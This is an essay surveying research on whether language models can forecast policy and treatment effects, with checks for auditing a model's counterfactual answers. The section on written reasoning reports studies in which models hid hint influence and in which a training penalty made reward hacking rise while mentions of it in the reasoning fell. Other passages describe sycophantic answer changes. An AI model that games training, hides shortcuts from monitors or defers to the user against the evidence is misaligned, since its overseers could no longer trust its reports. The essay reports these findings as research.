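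A simulation can also produce realistic answers and still get the effect wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in a trial of 11 ways to influence views and behaviour on climate change. The models' answers were nearly as close to the real ones as those from simple regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for the regressions. The errors were worse for actions than for beliefs. GPT-4o mini overstated how closely actions follow beliefs, with a correlation of 0.39 between them, compared with 0.11 in the real data.

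Li and Ji also found that giving the models examples from similar real people made individual answers more realistic but made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. This can happen because an effect is a difference between two groups. A simulation that is 5 points too high in both groups still gets the effect right, while one that is 2 points too high in one group and 2 points too low in the other is off by 4 points.

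Asking newer models directly for the effect works much better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) used the plans that researchers register before a study, which describe the treatment, participants and outcomes. She chose studies whose results first appeared in 2026 and asked six models without internet access to forecast each effect and give a range around it.

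Vivalt expressed the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies from person to person. If half of the people in a study have a job, one SD of employment is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 SD is 5 points. On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, or less than 3 points in this example. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082 SD. In an older collection of studies, averaging previous trials of the same treatment and outcome gave 0.093 SD. The collections differ, but it is still striking that a model given only a plan had a smaller error than an average of real trials of the same treatment and outcome.

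The median says little about the occasional large miss. Average squared error, which gives large misses more weight, looks like this for the same 862 questions:

| Forecaster | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always predicting no effect | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was therefore a little over half that of a forecaster who always predicted no effect. Some of the remaining error came from noise in the trials, which no forecaster could have predicted. After subtracting that noise where the papers allowed it, Vivalt found that GPT-6 Astra's error was less than half that of the average effect. Apart from GPT-5.1, the models differed little, so these results show no sign of the rapid gains that newer models have made in mathematics or programming.

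The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. They gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges did so 75% to 83% of the time. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors. People seem to be worse at this. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) collected human forecasts for 100 research projects and found that forecasters overestimated effects on average and that the more confident ones were less accurate. Expertise in the field did not help. No human forecasters answered the 2026 questions, so the two studies cannot show whether people or models would have done better.

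Leaked results are unlikely to explain the models' accuracy. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and dropped papers that had any. She also prompted the models for any results they had memorized. They reported results for some of the papers she had already excluded, but for none in the sample. When she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, the models' forecasts were still more accurate than using the average effect as the forecast.

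### Forecasting a change of policy

Nearly all of these studies were randomised trials. Effects are harder to isolate when a government or company changes a rule for everybody. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of such changes on Weibo, a Chinese social network where users can add fact-checking notes to posts. Weibo changed the scheme five times between 2023 and 2025, for instance by paying for approved notes. For each change, the forecasters had to say whether four measures, such as the number of notes submitted, would rise, fall or stay about the same, first over two weeks and then over a later period of about two months, which made 40 questions in total.

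On 40 questions about five policy changes, GPT-6 Astra got 66.7% right and 12 human forecasters averaged 50.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.3%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 51.7% and Qwen3.6 39.2%, where guessing would give about 33%. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the human forecasters is about seven questions, which could easily be luck because the eight questions about each change are likely to have related answers. All five changes took place before the end of GPT-6 Astra's training data, although that data is unlikely to include the daily counts that Fan and colleagues compiled.

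The correct answers in this test are less certain than those from a trial. Fan and colleagues used the trend before each policy change to project what activity would have been without it, and counted a difference of more than 20% as a rise or fall. If a news story brought many fact-checkers to Weibo in the same week, the increase would count as an effect of the policy. They say that the data do not establish causes. The test therefore measures how well models predict what happened after a policy, which is useful for planning but differs from predicting what the policy caused.

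### Why direction is easier than size

Correctly predicting whether a policy raises or lowers an outcome may not be enough to decide whether to adopt it. Suppose a training course costs €1,000 per person. A government has good reason to pay for the course if it raises a trainee's later earnings by €3,000, but probably not if it raises them by only €300. The prediction "increase" is correct in both cases. *EconCausal* records no effect sizes, so a government relying on a model with a perfect score on it could still fund the wrong courses.

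The sign of an effect is also easier to guess in published findings, because researchers tend to study policies that somebody expected to work, and journals have traditionally preferred clear results to findings of no effect. A forecaster can do well by predicting the effect the policy's supporters hoped for. That strategy fails for policies that have no effect, where the models in *EconCausal* were weakest. These are often the policies a finance ministry most wants to identify.

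When nobody has tried a policy, the forecaster also has to guess details that a research plan would specify. The plans that Vivalt used set out who would receive the treatment and what researchers would measure. Forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer, although the studies with longer plans may also have been easier to predict. Even with these plans, only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions that the models drafted were included in the main analysis. The rest were excluded mostly because the papers reported no clearly matching result. A minister's proposal usually contains much less detail than a research plan, and officials may change it before it takes effect.

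A national policy can also have effects that a trial would not reveal. If 500 people take a training course, they compete for jobs with thousands who did not, and local wages hardly change. If everyone takes it, employers can fill the same jobs at lower pay, or may move to the area to hire the better-trained workers. People also respond differently to a permanent rule than to a temporary trial, which is an example of the Lucas critique. A model could forecast the trial almost perfectly and still be far wrong about the national programme, so its error rate on trials such as Vivalt's is likely to understate its error on the programme.

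## Testing forecasts about outcomes that never happen

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of recession if the government raises a tax and a 40% chance if it does not. The government does not raise it. We can eventually check the 40% against what happens, but we will never learn whether the 60% was right, or whether the tax increase would have raised the risk by 20 points. A second forecaster who gave 10% and 40% would have the same record, even though the two disagree about whether raising the tax makes a recession more likely.

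Randomised trials can estimate the average effect of a treatment, which let Vivalt score models' forecasts against trial results. Nobody can run a trial on a war or a national tax, so researchers have looked for other ways to test forecasts about them.

### What an ordinary forecasting record is worth

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty, because someone who believes the probability is 70% expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.25 by reporting 90%.

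Even when the outcome is known, a language model's forecasting score can mislead. If the test uses past questions, the model's training data may contain the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways the answers can leak. Take a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model can deduce that the answer is "no" if it has evidence that the test is taking place in 2025, because a "yes" could not have been confirmed before 2026. At least 10% of the questions in one published data set were trivial for this kind of reason. Search results can also reveal later events, even with a date limit. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, a connection that arose only in 2021. A model can also copy the odds from a forecasting website and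 then appear to match human forecasters.

A single event can decide how forecasters rank. Suppose that 100 questions all depend on which of two equally likely candidates wins an election. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whoever wins, where lower is better. Another forecaster bets on one candidate and answers every question 95% or 5% accordingly, scoring 0.0025 if that candidate wins and 0.9025 otherwise. Betting gives a much worse average score, about 0.45, but if several forecasters bet on each candidate, one of them will rank first. That forecaster's score is not evidence that they know what the losing candidate would have done.

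The Brier score, where lower is better, also gives little weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but knows nothing about the even-odds questions scores about 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions scores about 0.10, and so ranks higher. A government worried about disasters might well prefer the first forecaster.

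### Playing both branches of a simulated world

In a computer game, researchers can observe what would have happened if something had been different. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technologies and fight. The researchers stop a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a written report on it. The forecaster then predicts the state of the game at intervals up to turn 270. One question might be whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To test a counterfactual, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the computer play on. Because they make the change themselves, the forecast concerns an intervention rather than an observation.

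The researchers tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Each model answered the same questions with and without being told of the change, and they compared both sets of answers with what happened in the changed game. All nine models made forecasts closer to the outcome when told of the change. The average gain was between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold.

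Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo test on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models. When the question contained a condition that changed nothing, the model's Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as its 0.169 with no condition. With the real change to a republic, the score was 0.360, worse than answering 50% every time. The researchers take this as a sign that the model reacted to the content of the change, not just to the word "if". But the 0.360 looks odd, because the other nine models all improved.

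Both results can be true because they involve different comparisons. As an invented example, suppose the question is whether a treasury will exceed 1,000 gold, and it does so only under the republic.

| Forecast that the treasury will exceed 1,000 gold | Score in the original game (it doesn't) | Score in the changed game (it does) |
|---|---|---|
| 37%, before hearing of the change | 0.137 | 0.397 |
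| 40%, after hearing of the change | | 0.360 |

In the changed game, telling the forecaster about the republic improves its score by 0.037, a gain similar to those of the nine models. The forecast moved in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. Comparing 0.137 with 0.360, however, makes the forecaster look much worse under the change.

The placebo test shows that Opus 4.5 reacted to the change, but not that the reaction made its forecasts more accurate, because an overreaction could produce the same figure. If the republic made no difference and the treasury stayed below 1,000 gold in both games, the score of a forecaster who moved from 41% to 60% would go from 0.168 to 0.360. To distinguish an overreaction from a good adjustment, the model's original forecasts would have to be scored against the changed game.

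Luck also affects the results, because two copies of the same game can diverge even when nothing is changed. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying each world many times. If a treasury passed 1,000 gold in 30 of 100 replays without the republic and 55 of 100 with it, the effect would be 25 percentage points. Researchers could score forecasts against that number. They can also use large numbers of simulated games to see how models handle disasters. In a related analysis, a model estimated treasury values that the outcome should fall below only 10% of the time. Towards the end of the game, about half of the outcomes fell below those values.

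Skill at forecasting in Freeciv may not carry over to forecasting the effects of policies. Models that made better ordinary forecasts in the game tended to do better on real-world questions, with a correlation of 0.43 across 30 models, but that comparison did not include forecasts of interventions. The game's civilisations follow fixed rules, whereas firms and voters adapt to a new policy. Lee and colleagues describe the two interventions as a demonstration that is too small to rank models.

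### Checking whether the answers fit together

Researchers can test some answers without waiting for any outcome, because probabilities have to obey rules. Suppose a model gives a safety bill a 40% chance of passing. It puts the chance of a major accident at 10% if the bill passes and 30% if it fails. The overall chance of an accident must then be

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%

If the model gives 35% when asked separately for the overall chance, its answers are incoherent, since no weighted average of 10% and 30% can exceed 30%. Anyone allowed to bet at the model's odds could make a certain profit. The bettor sells a contract for 35 cents that pays $1 if there is an accident. The bettor also buys two such contracts, one for 10 cents with a refund if the bill fails, and one for 30 cents with a refund if it passes. If there is an accident, the bettor pays out $1 and gets $1 back from whichever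 contract is still in force. With or without an accident, the profit is 25 cents if the bill passes and 5 cents if it fails.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this guaranteed profit to measure incoherence and applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models. One check required the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. Forecasters that broke this rule less were also more accurate. The correlation between incoherence and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions drawn from the news. For the rule in the safety bill example, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. OpenAI's o1-mini broke that rule substantially in nearly half of cases. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the correlation probably arises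 because stronger models are both more coherent and more accurate.

However coherent newer models become, they can still be wrong, as two invented models show:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bill passes | 40% | 40% |
| Accident if it passes | 10% | 40% |
| Accident if it fails | 30% | 10% |
| Accident overall | 22% | 22% |

Both sets of answers obey the rules, and the models disagree only about what the bill does, so at least one of them is wrong about that. More generally, any probability for the bill and any two for the accident will be coherent if the overall figure is calculated from the formula, so coherence cannot show which pair of accident probabilities is correct.

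A model that answers 50% to everything also passes several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to satisfy particular rules, the answers became more coherent under those rules but not reliably more accurate.

Another proxy measures whether a forecast appears to fit the condition it was given. In *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that forecasts quantities such as traffic under conditions described in words. For conditions that never occurred, they scored how well each forecast matched the description and the earlier data. On artificial data with known answers, the method that matched the description second best had the largest errors of the nine tested, though it also matched the earlier data worst, in line with its large errors. The method with the second-smallest average error matched the description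 worst. Gu and colleagues had also trained their own system to raise these matching scores, so its high scores on conditions that never occurred are weak evidence of accuracy.

### Forecasts that count only if something happens

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some event occurs, and it can be checked only if that event occurs. In conditional prediction markets, traders bet on such forecasts. A contract might pay $1 if Tesla's share price is above a certain level in six months, with traders refunded unless the board dismisses Elon Musk. A price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance that the shares will be above that level if he is dismissed, and a second market covers the case where he stays. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing partly by comparing such prices, a system he calls futarchy.

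In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that these prices also reflect why the condition came about. If an American president declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would infer that he was in an aggressive mood and might take other risks too. Suppose he is either cautious (80% likely), with a 1% risk of nuclear war, or aggressive (20% likely), with a 10% risk. A no-fly zone adds one percentage point to the risk in either case. If a cautious president would declare one 5% of the time and an aggressive president 50% of the time, the risk of war is 8.4% given a no-fly zone and 2.0% without one. Both figures are correct conditional probabilities, but the gap between them is more than six times the true effect. A language model that answers the same question may also infer the president's mood from the declaration.

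Letting the market make the decision does not solve the problem by itself. In Dynomight's thought experiment, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B either always lands heads (59% likely) or always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind it is before the market closes, because if B always lands tails, its price will collapse and their bets on it will be refunded. When a user of the prediction site Manifold set up this market, B's price rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

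In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that such prices can mislead, but says they do so only when new information arrives between the pricing and the decision. He proposes deciding as soon as the price is read, letting insiders trade, and including "wait" as an option. This solves the problem in the coin example, but it is less convincing for a minister, who keeps learning until she decides and cannot make everything she knows available to the market.

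Dynomight also proves that no payout rule can remove the problem as long as low prices cancel the market. Two traders may agree about every case where the market goes ahead but disagree about the cases where it is cancelled. Since cancelled bets only return the money, both will bid the same amount, and the price cannot reflect their disagreement.

The remedy is to make some decisions at random. Suppose a company rewards forecasters for improving on its current estimates, which give plan A a 30% chance of success and plan B 80%, and that it always picks the plan with the higher estimate. A forecaster knows that A's real chance is 60% and that the estimate for B is right. If she reports both honestly, she earns nothing, because the company picks B and never tests A. If she reports A honestly but claims that B has only a 50% chance, the company picks A, the worse plan, rewards her for correcting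 its estimate of A, and never tests her false claim about B.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a scheme that removes this incentive. The company gives every plan some chance of being chosen, and divides rewards and penalties for forecasts about the chosen plan by that chance. If it picks A 5% of the time, it multiplies rewards and penalties for forecasts about A by 20. On average, a forecaster then has as much at stake on each plan as if the company were certain to try it, so lying about B costs her money.

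Under this remedy, the company must sometimes choose a plan it thinks is worse. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead, as a less demanding version. But if a government would accept 60 of 100 proposals, this adds only 3 random rejections to the 40 deliberate ones, and only those 3 can be fairly compared with the proposals it adopts. Random choice suits small, repeated decisions, such as which factories receive extra inspections, but no government would use it to decide on a no-fly zone.

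### A language model inside an epidemic simulator

For a large, one-off decision, researchers can build a simulator, check it against what happened and then run the alternatives. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for COVID-19 in France. The simulation starts from a survey in which people recorded everyone they met on an ordinary day before the pandemic. Each week, a language model selects which of those contacts each person would keep, given the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic. Standard epidemic equations then calculate infections and hospital admissions from the remaining contacts, and the language model uses these results the following week.

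For 13 starting weeks in autumn 2020, the researchers gave the simulator the policies France went on to adopt but withheld later hospital admissions. The average error was 2.8% after one week and 21.7% after four. They then simulated policies France had not adopted. The simulator projected 45.8% more admissions over the next four weeks if France had kept its late-October measures instead of starting a second lockdown.

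The test on real policies gives some reason to trust the simulator, since those policies included the lockdown. But it can't show what people would have done without the lockdown. If rising deaths had frightened many into staying at home anyway, 45.8% is too high. The three language models the researchers tried also gave different averages for daily contacts during the second lockdown, ranging from 3.98 to 5.83. Only one of them, GPT-4o mini, produced the projections for alternative policies. The researchers hid the dates and the name of the disease, but the models may still have drawn on training data about the pandemic. Mao and colleagues say that the test does not establish the accuracy of any single counterfactual effect.

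The researchers also ran the epidemic equations on the assumption that everyone kept their pre-pandemic contacts throughout. This version matched total hospital admissions to within about 2%, because they had fitted a factor that scaled all contacts up or down. But it overestimated admissions among working-age adults by 24%, and it implies that a lockdown changes nobody's contacts. A simulator can therefore reproduce the actual total and still be useless for comparing policies. A more demanding test would be to predict the difference in admissions between two similar regions that locked down on different dates.

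## Examining a machine counterfactual step by step

Suppose an official asks a language model whether licensing crane operators would have prevented their country's recent tower crane accidents. The model answers: "Yes. If the ministry had required a licence from 2021, most of the 40 serious accidents since then would not have happened. Untrained operators were at the controls in 30 of them, and countries with licensing have far fewer such accidents." To decide how much to rely on this answer, the official can ask seven questions, most of them borrowed from courts, economists and political scientists.

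| Question | Source of the criterion |
|---|---|
| Is the antecedent clear? | The six criteria from the study of world politics |
| What takes the place of the act? | American damages law |
| Which facts stay fixed? | Pearl's causal models and minimal rewriting |
| Which generalisation carries the claim? | Strassfeld's study of American cases, and *Joiner* |
| Do the data support it? | Rule 702 |
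| How often is the source wrong on similar questions? | *Daubert* |
| Does the answer survive rewording and reversal? | Consistency checks on forecasters |

### From the rule to the alternative world

"A licensing rule" could mean a short written test or 200 hours of supervised practice. It could cover every operator or only new ones. If it covered only new ones, most cranes would have had the same operators a year later. The model gave one verdict for all of these rules. Models tend to fill such gaps silently, as GPT-4o usually did in *EconCausal*. Newer models may do better, but it is safer to have the model list the possible rules and answer for each one.

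The next question, which decided *Grain Processing*, is what would have happened instead. The model's answer removes the untrained operators but doesn't replace them with anyone. If there were too few licensed operators, builders might have given them longer shifts or lifted loads with mobile cranes. Accidents with mobile cranes are not among the 40, so the model's claim could be true even if just as many workers had been hurt. The ministry might also have cut site inspections to pay for a licensing office. Most tests cannot show whether a language model would raise such points unprompted, because the test question states the alternative. The official should ask directly who would have operated the cranes and what the ministry would have stopped doing.

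A counterfactual should keep the facts that the rule would not have affected, such as the wind and the age of the cranes, but change operators' wages and hours, which the rule would have affected. Models sometimes bring back something that the counterfactual removed. *FLEx* (2026) reproduces a *CounterBench* question about made-up events, in which Blorn causes Fizo, and either one is enough to start a chain of events that ends in Jext. The chain did start, and the question is whether Jext would occur without Fizo. The model reasoned that Blorn must have occurred and would therefore cause Fizo, even though the question is about a case without Fizo. It concluded that Jext would still occur, which is right because Blorn is enough on its own, but then gave "no" as its final answer.

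The same mistake in the crane case would be to assume the rule is in force and then argue that builders would have kept hiring untrained operators because they cost less. Some builders might well have broken the rule, but the model's answer should then include how many, with its estimate lowered to match.

### The evidence behind the claim

The model's claim depends on the generalisation that trained operators have fewer accidents, which may be true only of people who chose to train. They may already be more careful, or work for firms that maintain their cranes well, in which case a compulsory course would achieve less than the comparison suggests. The foreign evidence has a similar weakness, because countries that license crane operators may also inspect building sites more often. A judge following *Joiner* would want to know what connects those countries to this one. The *EconCausal* results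 showed that many models neglect that connection and copy the precedent. It helps to ask for a country where licensing failed, and for a reason to expect a better result at home.

The figure of 30 untrained operators sounds damning, but it means little without knowing how much of the work they did. Trained operators had the other 10 accidents. If everyone had had the trained operators' accident rate, the result would have been:

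| Share of crane hours worked by untrained operators | Accidents at the trained operators' rate | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13 | 27 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 40 | 0 |

In the last row, untrained operators worked three-quarters of the hours and had three-quarters of the accidents, so their accident rate was the same as that of trained operators. "Most" is correct only if untrained operators worked less than half of the hours and training explains the whole difference in accident rates. Current models can easily do this arithmetic when asked. But if nobody recorded the hours, the claim lacks the sufficient facts or data that Rule 702 requires, however capable the model is. Someone also has to check the figure of 30 against the accident reports.

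The official can estimate the model's error rate by collecting about 20 older safety rules whose effects researchers have measured and asking the model about each in the same form. The list should include rules that failed and, where possible, results too recent to be in the model's training data. The estimate will be rough, because if the model gets 16 of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

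Published benchmarks are often larger, but their averages are a poor guide to whether one answer about cranes is correct, because accuracy varies widely between questions. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, differences between the policies accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in correctness that remained after allowing for the model and the prompt. Roughly 80% of all answers were right, but only 38% were right about laws that let people carry concealed guns.

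### Asking again in different words

The official can ask for the probability that the rule would have prevented at least half of the accidents and then, in a fresh conversation, for the probability that it would not have. The two should add up to 100%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran this check on GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. The squared gap between the sum and 100% averaged 0.047, the same as if every pair of forecasts had missed by about 22 percentage points.

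Forcing answers to agree does not necessarily make them more accurate. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together, which reduced inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9%. A language model without that training removed every inconsistency but worsened the Brier score by 4%. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast reduced inconsistency by 15% overall but made the errors on opposite questions 46% larger.

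*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) offers some contrary evidence, reporting excellent scores for most models on two simple consistency checks. The results may differ because those checks compare the outcomes of a single event, which a model can rate side by side, whereas Yuan and colleagues asked each question separately. People usually ask a chatbot their questions separately too.

Yes-or-no questions also need to be asked in reverse. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether using a certain tool would be wise, and then whether it would be unwise or a mistake. Five models reversed their answers, as they should. Four others, three of them from the Qwen family, mostly answered "no" to both questions. *FramingQA* (2026) kept the evidence the same and varied the question's framing. No model answered every yes-or-no version correctly for even one set of evidence.

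It also helps to vary irrelevant details, such as the colour of the cranes, because an answer that changes with them is not very reliable. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for probabilities about share prices and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee from contradictions between those probabilities. For the model they studied most closely, irrelevant details could increase that profit tenfold, and telling the model which forecasting procedure to follow also increased it. Across 15 models, the profit varied about a hundredfold while accuracy varied little, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

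### Telling users what they want to hear

A model may give a more favourable answer about licensing if the question mentions the minister's enthusiasm for it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave recent models factual questions, each with a suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. Half of the suggestions were correct, so changing the answer was sometimes an improvement.

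| Who made the suggestion | Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it | Claude Opus 5 adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 78% | 21% |
| A source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook | 98% | 27% |

If a tendency to please the user explained the models' behavior, their answers should have changed when the prompt said that only an independent grader would see them, but they hardly did. Shapira and colleagues therefore argue that the models give too much weight to claims in the prompt in general, and that deference to the user is one case of this. If so, pasting in a lobby group's report could distort the answer more than revealing the minister's opinion, especially if the report looks authoritative.

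Opus 5's resistance had a drawback, because it also ignored many good suggestions. Similarly, instructions against flattery made models less willing to accept even reliable sources. A better approach is to ask first without opinions or reports, then add the evidence one piece at a time to see which piece changes the answer.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out a chain of thought, and any of them will explain an answer on request. Researchers call either kind of account faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. For hints that encouraged the model to agree with a suggested answer, the rate was 53.9%.

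The final answer usually reveals less than the reasoning about what influenced the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined about 10,500 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases.

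Training can make written reasoning less informative. Models sometimes learn to score well in training by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant. The run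 with the penalty was small and separate from any model Google released.

Explanations are still useful on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each would answer about a slightly different patient. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanation helped a little more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, so it seems to contain some information that other models don't have.

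But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

The official can test the crane answer the same way. If the model's explanation is that the 30 untrained operators were decisive, the official can change the number to 10 and ask again in a fresh conversation. If the answer is still "most", the explanation was wrong or incomplete. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a variant in which the model generates a small change meant to reverse its answer, and the researchers make that change and see whether the answer flips.

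### A convincing answer

How convincing the answer sounds should carry no weight. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems and people argued for policy positions in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. Most of the advantage seems to have come from how much the AI systems said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had had extra coaching.

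The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the other side had lied or made things up. These systems had instructions to persuade, unlike the official's model, and some were more accurate than the human speakers. Still, a long answer full of crane statistics is likely to impress because it makes so many claims. One defence is to delete every sentence that does not help answer one of the seven questions, then judge what remains.

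### What does not carry over from human experts

Courts take an expert's qualifications as evidence of competence because human skills tend to go together. An engineer who has spent 20 years on crane safety can be trusted not to answer "no" to both a question and its opposite, but a model may write fluently about crane engineering and still do that. Experts also risk prosecution if they lie under oath and may lose future work if they are careless, while a model faces no comparable penalty.

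Cross-examining a model is also less informative than cross-examining a human expert. When an expert backs down under a lawyer's questioning, the jury has probably learned something about the opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes earlier research in which a bare "are you sure?" made ten models change their answers 46% of the time on average. A model may back down even though its first answer was right, or stand firm only because it rarely changes its answers. It is more useful to give the model something specific, such as the missing figure for crane hours, and check whether its new answer follows from it.

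Defenders of machine counterfactuals can reply that human experts set a low standard. The parties choose and pay their experts, who therefore seldom testify against the side that hired them. An expert also cannot forget the first analysis and start afresh. With a model, one side can run the crane question a thousand times, with a stricter rule, newer cranes or no mention of the minister, and the opposing side can run the same tests.

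This is a strong reply, and several of the checks above depend on it. But repeated runs expose unstable answers much better than they expose stable mistakes. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) calculated how often repeated runs would settle on the same wrong answer if each run were an independent draw at the model's average accuracy. For three of four sets of results on difficult science questions, the calculation gave 0.6% or less. The actual figures were between 42% and 60%, partly because some questions are harder than others and a model tends to get the harder ones wrong every time.

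Being able to repeat runs easily also helps anyone who wants a particular answer. If 30% of runs give the answer a lobby group wants, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing it at least once, and the group can publish that one. Anyone who receives a machine counterfactual should therefore ask for every run and the exact version of the model, as well as the prompts.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the licensing rule costs 10, in millions of euros, and yields 15 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Before asking the model, the official thinks it equally likely to work or fail. The expected benefit is 7.5, so the rule is not worth adopting on that basis. The model then answers that it works. If the model is right 84% of the time, about as often as the best one in *EconCausal*, and equally good at recognising rules that work and rules that don't, the probability becomes

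0.5 × 0.84 / (0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.16) = 84%

The expected benefit is now 0.84 × 15 = 12.6, so the rule is worth its cost. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives a probability of 60% and an expected benefit of 9, so the official should reject the rule. The rule is worth its cost only if the probability is above two-thirds, and a test in which the model got 16 of 20 rules right is too small to show whether it is.

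The starting odds matter as much as the model's accuracy. If only one such rule in five works, a "yes" from the model that is right 84% of the time raises the probability that the rule works to 57%, for an expected benefit of 8.5. It also matters whether a second answer is independent. Starting from even odds, if two independent sources that are each right 60% of the time agree that the rule works, the probability rises to 69% and the expected benefit to 10.4. An official who mistook two runs of one model for two such sources could adopt a rule that is not worth its cost.

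A single accuracy figure can also hide a tendency to say "yes". If 84% of the rules in a test had worked, a model that answered "yes" to everything would score 84%, but its "yes" about the cranes would not change the odds.

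## Using machine counterfactuals in policy and AI safety decisions

Governments have so far used language models more to write documents and play out scenarios than to predict a policy's effects. Drafting still involves prediction, because an agency that proposes a rule has to explain what the rule would achieve.

### Drafting rules and checking impact assessments

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. Staff would check the drafts before they went to the White House office that reviews federal rules. One employee took this to mean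 proofreading. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees over the previous year, including more than 100 lawyers.

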